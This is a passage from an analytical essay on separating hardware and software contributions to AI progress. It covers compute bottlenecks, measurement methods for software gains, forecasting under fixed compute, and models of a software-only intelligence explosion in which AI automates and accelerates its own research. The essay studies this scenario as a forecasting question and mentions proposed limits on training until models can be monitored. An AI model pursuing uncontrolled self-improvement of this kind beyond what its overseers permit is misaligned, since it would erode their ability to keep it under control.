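If AI did all the research, the same fivefold cut would make progress about 3.5 times slower, because the chips would run the researchers as well as the experiments. An exponent of 0.43 for experiments and 0.32 for the number of AI researchers working in parallel gives a slowdown of 5^0.75, or about 3.3 times. The commenter thought these exponents were slightly low and rounded up to 3.5. Research would therefore depend more on hardware after automation than before it, and data on human researchers would not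 show this directly.

These exponents make a large difference to a long-run split. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and software threefold, which makes hardware's share 59%, counted in doublings. Suppose also that researchers and research compute grow equally fast, and that software progress keeps pace with their combined growth. If we credit hardware with the software progress that came from more research compute, its share rises to 68% with an exponent of 0.20, 78% with 0.45 and 86% with 0.67. These higher shares measure how much progress would have been lost if the stock of chips had never grown, which is a different quantity from the 59% and doesn't replace it.

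### A model in which algorithms wait for compute

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out what happens if software can't be used without enough training compute. The usual model is

C = A·T

where C is AI capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A tenfold improvement in algorithms is then worth as much as ten times the compute. The appendix compares this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

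C = min(A, T)·T

Here, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose that T is 100. Improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, as in the usual model. Improving it again to 1,000 does nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T then also rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000. The tenfold increase in compute has made AI a hundred times more capable, and half of that gain, counted in doublings, comes from algorithms that had already been developed.

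A researcher who calculated software quality as the remainder, C/T, would get the timing of software progress wrong. The remainder stays at 100 while the algorithms improve from 100 to 1,000, then rises to 1,000 when the new machines arrive, even though nobody discovered anything that year.

In this model, capability can't rise above T² if compute stops growing. Even if AI researchers found many better algorithms, they would need larger machines to get past that level.

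The paper doesn't claim that AI works like this, and the record of small models is evidence against the extreme version. The paper says that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, though part of this may be due to faster chips. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in nanochat's 600-fold saving, which leaves a hundredfold gain from software. Even then, the efficiency of software for reaching GPT-2's level almost doubled every year, with no need for larger training runs. But the researchers who made those improvements had ever larger research budgets, and some of the improvements may have come from work on much larger models.

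The appendix also explains how researchers' choices could have produced the historical bias towards large runs. If useful algorithms often had to wait for compute, we might expect to know which design would produce superintelligence and lack only the machines to run it. We know of no such design, perhaps because researchers have little reason to look for one and no way to test it. They work on methods for machines that they have or expect to have soon.

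On this view, researchers facing a permanent limit on compute would turn to methods for small runs, as would AI systems told to improve themselves on fixed hardware. The past bias would then be weak evidence of how far software could go without more compute. We don't know how quickly research could change direction, because leading companies have never had to plan for a long period without growth in compute.

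### Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic provided some of the best evidence against a close link between software progress and ever larger training runs. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

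*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the total includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. So the company was not simply moving compute into a stage that the total leaves out. A reply to the post notes that, because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

Kaplan's comparison of three older models shows that capability can rise without better pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Better reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the difference, but reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from software.

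The 10²⁶ figure is a ceiling, so Anthropic's typical training run could have grown tenfold during the year and still ended below it. But models below this ceiling did advance the frontier, which should not have happened if algorithms needed the very largest training runs to be useful.

Kaplan's evidence bears much less on research compute, which Kaplan still considers perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If Anthropic divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, it uses 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on experiments for every 10²⁶ FLOP on final training runs. The methods that make modest training runs so productive may result from enormous research budgets. Anthropic has started to publish some of the relevant data, including how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

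Research compute also complicates a recent estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli objected that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that this compute also contributed to the acceleration.

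Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed of research through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour. If compute grows in proportion, doubling both labour and compute is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls from 80% to less than half, and that this doesn't depend on the exact formula. The starting figure is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

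Tadepalli's correction also leaves open whether the effect of the extra compute should be credited to AI. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could still count its effect as part of AI's contribution. But the same AI tools would have sped up research less if the chips had not been available.

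## Carrying a measured split into the future

A forecaster can project a measured split between hardware and software forward, but the result depends on what happens to compute. The work goes in this order:

1. State whether compute will keep growing at its old rate, grow more slowly or stay fixed.
2. Name the reference software and keep to it.
3. Measure the effects of hardware and software over a recent, short interval.
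4. Link several short intervals instead of comparing two distant systems directly.
5. Widen the range as the forecast gets longer.
6. Name the events that would void the estimate, such as a new architecture or a new type of chip.

If compute and research both continue as before, one can extend the overall trend and ignore the split between hardware and software. The split starts to matter when compute leaves its trend, which could happen because chips, power or money run short, or because companies choose to slow down. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

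### Growing, slowing and fixed compute

Suppose training compute has grown 4-fold a year and software gains, measured against one old program, have grown 3-fold a year. Suppose also that the software gains rise in proportion to compute^0.25.

Part of the threefold growth then comes from larger training runs. Quadrupling the compute raises the gain by a factor of 4^0.25, or 1.41, even if nobody improves the software. New software accounts for the remaining factor of 3/1.41, or 2.12 a year. At fixed compute, five years of software progress therefore give a 43-fold gain, whereas compounding the measured rate would give a 243-fold gain.

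| Growth in compute | Growth in software gain | Growth in effective compute | Simple forecast | Effective compute after five years | Simple forecast after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× | 12× | 12× | 249,000× | 249,000× |
| 2× a year | 2.5× | 5.0× | 6× | 3,300× | 7,800× |
| None | 2.12× | 2.12× | 3× | 43× | 243× |

The simple forecast is exactly right if compute keeps growing on trend, even though it counts gains from scale as software progress, because its overestimate of software's contribution cancels its underestimate of scale's. If compute growth slows, the errors no longer cancel.

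These figures assume that researchers keep inventing as fast as they did while compute was growing. If invention slows without new hardware, as Hanson's explanation implies, 43-fold is too high. If the doubling rate halved, five years at fixed compute would give a gain of about 6.6-fold.

The numbers also depend on the choice of reference software. Suppose that all the dependence on scale comes from one old change that every recent program shares, such as the switch to transformers. Each doubling of a recent program's compute is then worth 1.25 doublings of the old program's compute. The yearly gain at fixed compute is 1.83-fold when measured against last year's software and 1.83^1.25, or 2.12-fold, when measured against the old program. Both figures describe the same progress, and a forecaster can use either as long as they predict future capabilities from the scaling curve of the same reference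 program.

The correction matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. According to its text, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the limit in five years would perform as well as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's software. With the invented numbers above, it would match a run of only 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Forethought concludes that a cap would hold back AI for longer than earlier estimates suggested, which weakens the case for also restricting research.

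The reverse policy looks harder. A plan called AI 2040 would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that people running such large training runs could avoid finding better algorithms, because the advantages of those algorithms become obvious at scale. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

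### Davidson's two yearly measurements

In November 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought described two ways for an AI company to measure a year of software progress. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms.

The natural way to calculate the gain is to estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the 2026 model's performance. If they would need 10²⁶ FLOP and the 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁵, the gain is 10²⁶/(3 × 10²⁵), or about 3-fold. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this.

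For a forecast at fixed compute, the company should also train a smaller model using the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The gain in the first calculation was larger only because the new algorithms were used with more compute.

Davidson accepts that the first calculation is biased, but thinks the bias is small if companies compare their algorithms every few months, as they probably do.

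We can test this by extending the example over five years. Without rounding, the first measurement is 3.33-fold, which is 1.33 times the second. Suppose that compute keeps tripling every year and that each year's new methods depend on scale as much as the first year's did. The table shows how far apart the two kinds of measurement are after five years, depending on how often the company makes them and links the results.

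| Comparisons over five years | First measurement divided by second |
|---|---|
| One, five years apart | 1,300 |
| Five, a year apart | 4.2 |
| Twenty, three months apart | 1.4 |
| Sixty, a month apart | 1.1 |

Davidson's argument holds up well here. Shortening the interval reduces both the growth in compute and the number of new methods, so halving the interval cuts the bias in each comparison to a quarter (on a logarithmic scale). The company then needs twice as many comparisons to cover the same period, so the total bias halves. Yearly comparisons are still too far apart for a five-year forecast, since a bias of a third each year compounds to more than fourfold over five years.

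Very frequent comparisons accumulate measurement error. If sixty monthly comparisons are each off by about 5% and the errors are independent, the linked total is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. If all of them are 5% too high, perhaps because the company tunes its new algorithms more carefully than its old ones, the total is almost 19 times the true value. A few comparisons a year may therefore be better than monthly ones.

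Even an accurate chain doesn't measure progress at fixed compute. In the example, each comparison uses the compute of its own time, so the last uses more than 80 times as much as the first. The chain measures how fast researchers improved software while larger and larger runs gave them new possibilities to explore. Forethought describes these possibilities as a series of pools of algorithms, each becoming available at a certain amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have only the pools they had already reached.

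That could make future progress slower than the chain suggests, but Forethought points out that it could also make it faster. If each scale has its own pool, knowing the size of past pools does little to help predict the size of the next. A company that reached 10³² FLOP before its compute stopped growing might find many methods that are useless at 10²⁷.

### Methods that pay off long after their discovery

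Frequent measurement doesn't solve the problem of methods that people discover long before they are worth using. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain in small runs and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company adopts the method while its runs are small, the next comparison shows a 1.1-fold gain. Later comparisons don't count the rest of the gain as software progress, because the old and new programs both use the method.

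Suppose the company instead waits to adopt the method until its training runs reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A comparison made a month later shows a 4-fold gain from software, and the gain is nearly the same at the old and new amounts of compute. But most of that gain would not have occurred if compute had stopped growing when researchers discovered the method. Davidson's second measurement misses this because it corrects only for growth in compute between the two comparisons, and here the growth happened earlier.

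To find out how much this matters, a company could list the methods it adopted each year and test how much compute each would have saved at the scale of training runs when researchers first proposed it. If most would have been worth using immediately, past gains would be a better guide to progress at fixed compute. If many became useful only in larger runs, software progress might continue for a while after compute stopped growing, as the company adopted methods that had recently become useful, and then slow down.

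Delayed methods can also make a recent interval unrepresentative. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. Someone who followed the third step of the procedure too literally would measure only the second period and project its faster decline forward.

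gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have fixed its training problems, applied two years of ordinary research and then used compute that it had been unable to use before. The steep line would then show two years of software progress and delayed growth in compute squeezed into a few months.

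gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim that it is definitely true. But it shows why the interval should be short in compute and still include several generations of models. The chess program Rybka had the same problem in Grace's data, where almost all of several years' progress came in one leap.

### How fast the range should widen

The exponent of 0.25 in the worked example is invented. Suppose a forecaster knows only that it lies between 0 and 0.5. At fixed compute, software then grows between 1.5- and 3-fold a year. After one year, the highest estimate is twice the lowest. After five years, the estimates range from 7.6- to 243-fold, so the highest is 32 times the lowest. If compute instead keeps growing 4-fold a year, uncertainty about the exponent makes no difference to the forecast.

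Real estimates are less certain than this. Anson Ho's 80% range for software progress in the Epoch AI review is 2- to 50-fold a year. If the true rate is constant but unknown, that range compounds over five years to between 32-fold and more than 300 million-fold. Most of the range reflects uncertainty about a rate that affects every year, so there is little reason to narrow it for a longer forecast. If it described variation from year to year instead, good and bad years would partly cancel.

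A range of this kind doesn't cover a change in how people build AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of capabilities has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete also started to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came at roughly the time companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Extending the index's earlier trend from April 2024 would have predicted only a little over half of the improvement that followed.

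It is better to list in advance the events that could make an estimate less valid, because almost any surprise can look like a special case afterwards. A new architecture can change how quickly performance improves with compute, as the transformer did. A new type of chip that is much faster at some operations than others can change which software is best. An estimate based on pretraining becomes much less useful once companies spend most of their compute on reinforcement learning, and an estimate based on human researchers becomes less useful once AI does the research.

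### Could software progress sustain itself?

The longest projections of software progress come from the debate over a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while hardware stays roughly fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen after AI could do all the work of AI researchers. Better software would make these automated researchers more capable or more numerous, and they would improve the software further. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

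In Eth and Davidson's model, the outcome depends on the ratio

r = (growth rate of software efficiency)/(growth rate of research effort)

If r is above 1, doubling the total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. The same chips can then do more than twice as much research, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. They took the midpoint of two estimates. The first, eight months for training efficiency, leaves out improvements made to models after training. The second, a rough estimate of four months for the efficiency of running models, includes some savings from cheaper hardware and competition. They concluded that software efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, so r was probably above 1.

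The eight-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues' data for 2012 to 2023, when training compute grew about a million-fold. Eth and Davidson therefore used progress from a period of rapid compute growth to predict progress with no compute growth. If some of the earlier gains depended on scale, their estimate of r is too high.

In Davidson's later example, replacing the 3.33-fold gain with the 2.5-fold gain lowers r by 24%, because r uses growth rates on a logarithmic scale. With comparisons every three months, the correction is about 7%. Davidson calls such corrections small, but even a small one can decide the outcome if r is close to 1. Published central estimates of r range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

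In the Epoch AI review, Ho finds reasons to adjust r both up and down. Most estimates assumed that software improved 3-fold a year, while Ho's best guess is 10-fold, which would roughly double r if nothing else changed. But the models attribute all software progress to research effort, sometimes together with compute for experiments. If larger training runs produced many of the gains, the models overstate researchers' contribution.

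Ho came to see an explosion as less likely, though still possible, and put the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year at about 15%. AIs doing research might find methods that work much better at existing scales, even if human researchers haven't. They might also improve training data or reinforcement learning environments, and these improvements may depend less on scale than architectural changes do.

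The strongest evidence for a compute bottleneck comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most of the gain they could explain came from two scale-dependent changes. But a scale-dependent method can still help a lot at fixed compute. Forethought calculates from the first version of the Gundlach paper that software efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, and would have doubled about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using the slower rate would nearly halve an estimate of r based on the faster one.

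Even the slower rate may overstate future progress, because it comes almost entirely from replacing LSTMs with transformers. A forecaster who projects it forward assumes that researchers will keep making discoveries of that size. On the other hand, the experiments behind this rate don't count gains from better data.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli argued that a single r hides an important difference between two kinds of software progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI research as many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much useful work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

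If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks people still have to do limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks with the same chips, so each task gets less computing power. A lasting acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress.

Tadepalli measures each with its own ratio:

r_E = g_ν/g_R

r_C = k·s·g_h/((1 − σ)·g_R)

Here g is a yearly growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency grows at g_ν = 0.92, about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at g_R = 0.86, about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r_E = 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

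To calculate r_C, Tadepalli starts from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which grows at g_h = 1.93. Software's share of this growth is s = 0.46. The parameter k = 1.31 describes how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths, and implies that each doubling of task length lets AI do about 60% of the remaining work. The parameter σ = 0.61 measures how easily one task can replace another. Together these values give an r_C of about 3.5, so efficiency looks like the tighter limit.

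Tadepalli drew all the inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence and found an explosion in 49% of cases. Capability alone was sufficient in another 37%, efficiency alone was sufficient in 7%, and neither was sufficient in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are rough and the data come from the past.

The software share of 0.46 is the kind of split AI Impacts warned about. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the underlying rate of software progress while training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, but Tadepalli applies the share to a future with fixed compute. If software gains rise as compute^0.25, the share falls to about 0.32 and r_C to about 2.4. The split changes a lot, but r_C is still well above 1, and Tadepalli finds that the software share accounts for only about 1% of the uncertainty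 about an explosion.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45%, more than all the other inputs together. Among the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli combined four estimates of this rate:

| Evidence | Yearly gain | Weight | r_E from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 1/2 | 1.36 |
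| Compute for pretraining language models | 2.7× | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute for image recognition | 2.5× | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Scale-independent gains in Gundlach and colleagues | 1.1× | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The last estimate spreads Gundlach and colleagues' 2.6-fold gain from scale-independent changes over 2012–2023. Its weight could determine whether r_E stays above 1. If the other three estimates keep their relative weights, raising its weight from 17% to 23% lowers r_E to 1, and removing it raises r_E to 1.26.

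It is probably too low for this purpose, because it excludes the benefit that scale-dependent methods bring at fixed compute. Forethought's 13-month doubling time includes that benefit and would give an r_E of about 1.2. But the estimates for pretraining and image recognition probably need a correction in the other direction, since both come from periods when compute grew quickly. The estimate from running costs is closest to the quantity the model uses, but it is based on a few open models over less than two years.

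The choice of research input matters just as much. Counting compute for experiments as well as staff raises g_R to about 1.15, which lowers r_E to 0.80. Tadepalli uses this as the upper end of the range because the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiments. If AI can choose research directions better than any person can, the model includes this only as a gain in efficiency. In the model, AI also never takes over all research tasks.

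r_E is so close to 1 that the existing data can't settle the question. Davidson's two measurements would help by showing how fast software improves when compute stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

Newer evidence has moved Davidson towards expecting an explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's finding of a large acceleration at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because automated research could still run into diminishing returns.

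### Biological anchors and the AI Futures model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as biological anchors, shows how much a low estimate of software progress can matter over decades. Cotra used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 software. She then reduced this requirement each year to allow for better software, and estimated when someone could afford the remaining compute. The median date was around 2050.

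According to the Epoch AI review, the writer Scott Alexander argued that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Cotra's estimate later moved to the 2030s. One sensible reason for the low assumption was that researchers work hard to improve benchmark scores, so those gains may overstate gains on everything else.

A hypothetical example shows how the effect of such an assumption accumulates. Suppose the largest training run falls short of the requirement by a factor of 10 million, and compute doubles every year. Closing the gap takes about 17 years if software improves 1.3-fold a year, but about 9 years if it improves 3-fold.

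Cotra stated a path for compute and named the reference software, as in the first two steps of the procedure. But the compute requirement was many powers of ten larger than any training run of 2020, so nobody could test how the reference software would perform at that scale. The evidence on software progress was also thin. One of the main measurements available in 2020 was OpenAI's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. That measurement covered only one task and much smaller models.

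The 2026 model from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, covers a much shorter period. It uses effective compute alone to predict how good AI will be at coding and at choosing research directions. In the model, AI that is better at these tasks speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute and improves the AI further.

Using effective compute in this way assumes that making software ten times as efficient is equivalent to having ten times the compute, for research judgement as well as for predicting text. This assumption is fairly safe while both grow in their usual proportions. In an intelligence explosion, software would improve enormously while compute hardly changed. A one-year forecast could therefore be a long extrapolation, because it would involve a mixture of hardware and software unlike any that people have measured.

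The model predicted recent progress poorly even before reaching that point. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

They responded by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. In these, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These dates agree to within about a year and a half, which is somewhat reassuring, but several of the methods depend on the same METR report. Filtering also keeps a small and unusual set of histories, which may match the recent acceleration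 for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

The figure of 1.7 itself depends on a split, because it comes from attributing 80% of METR's estimated twofold acceleration to AI (2^0.8 is about 1.7). If Tadepalli is right that AI's share falls below half after accounting for extra research compute, the speedup from AI is less than about 1.4-fold, and the filter would select a different set of histories.
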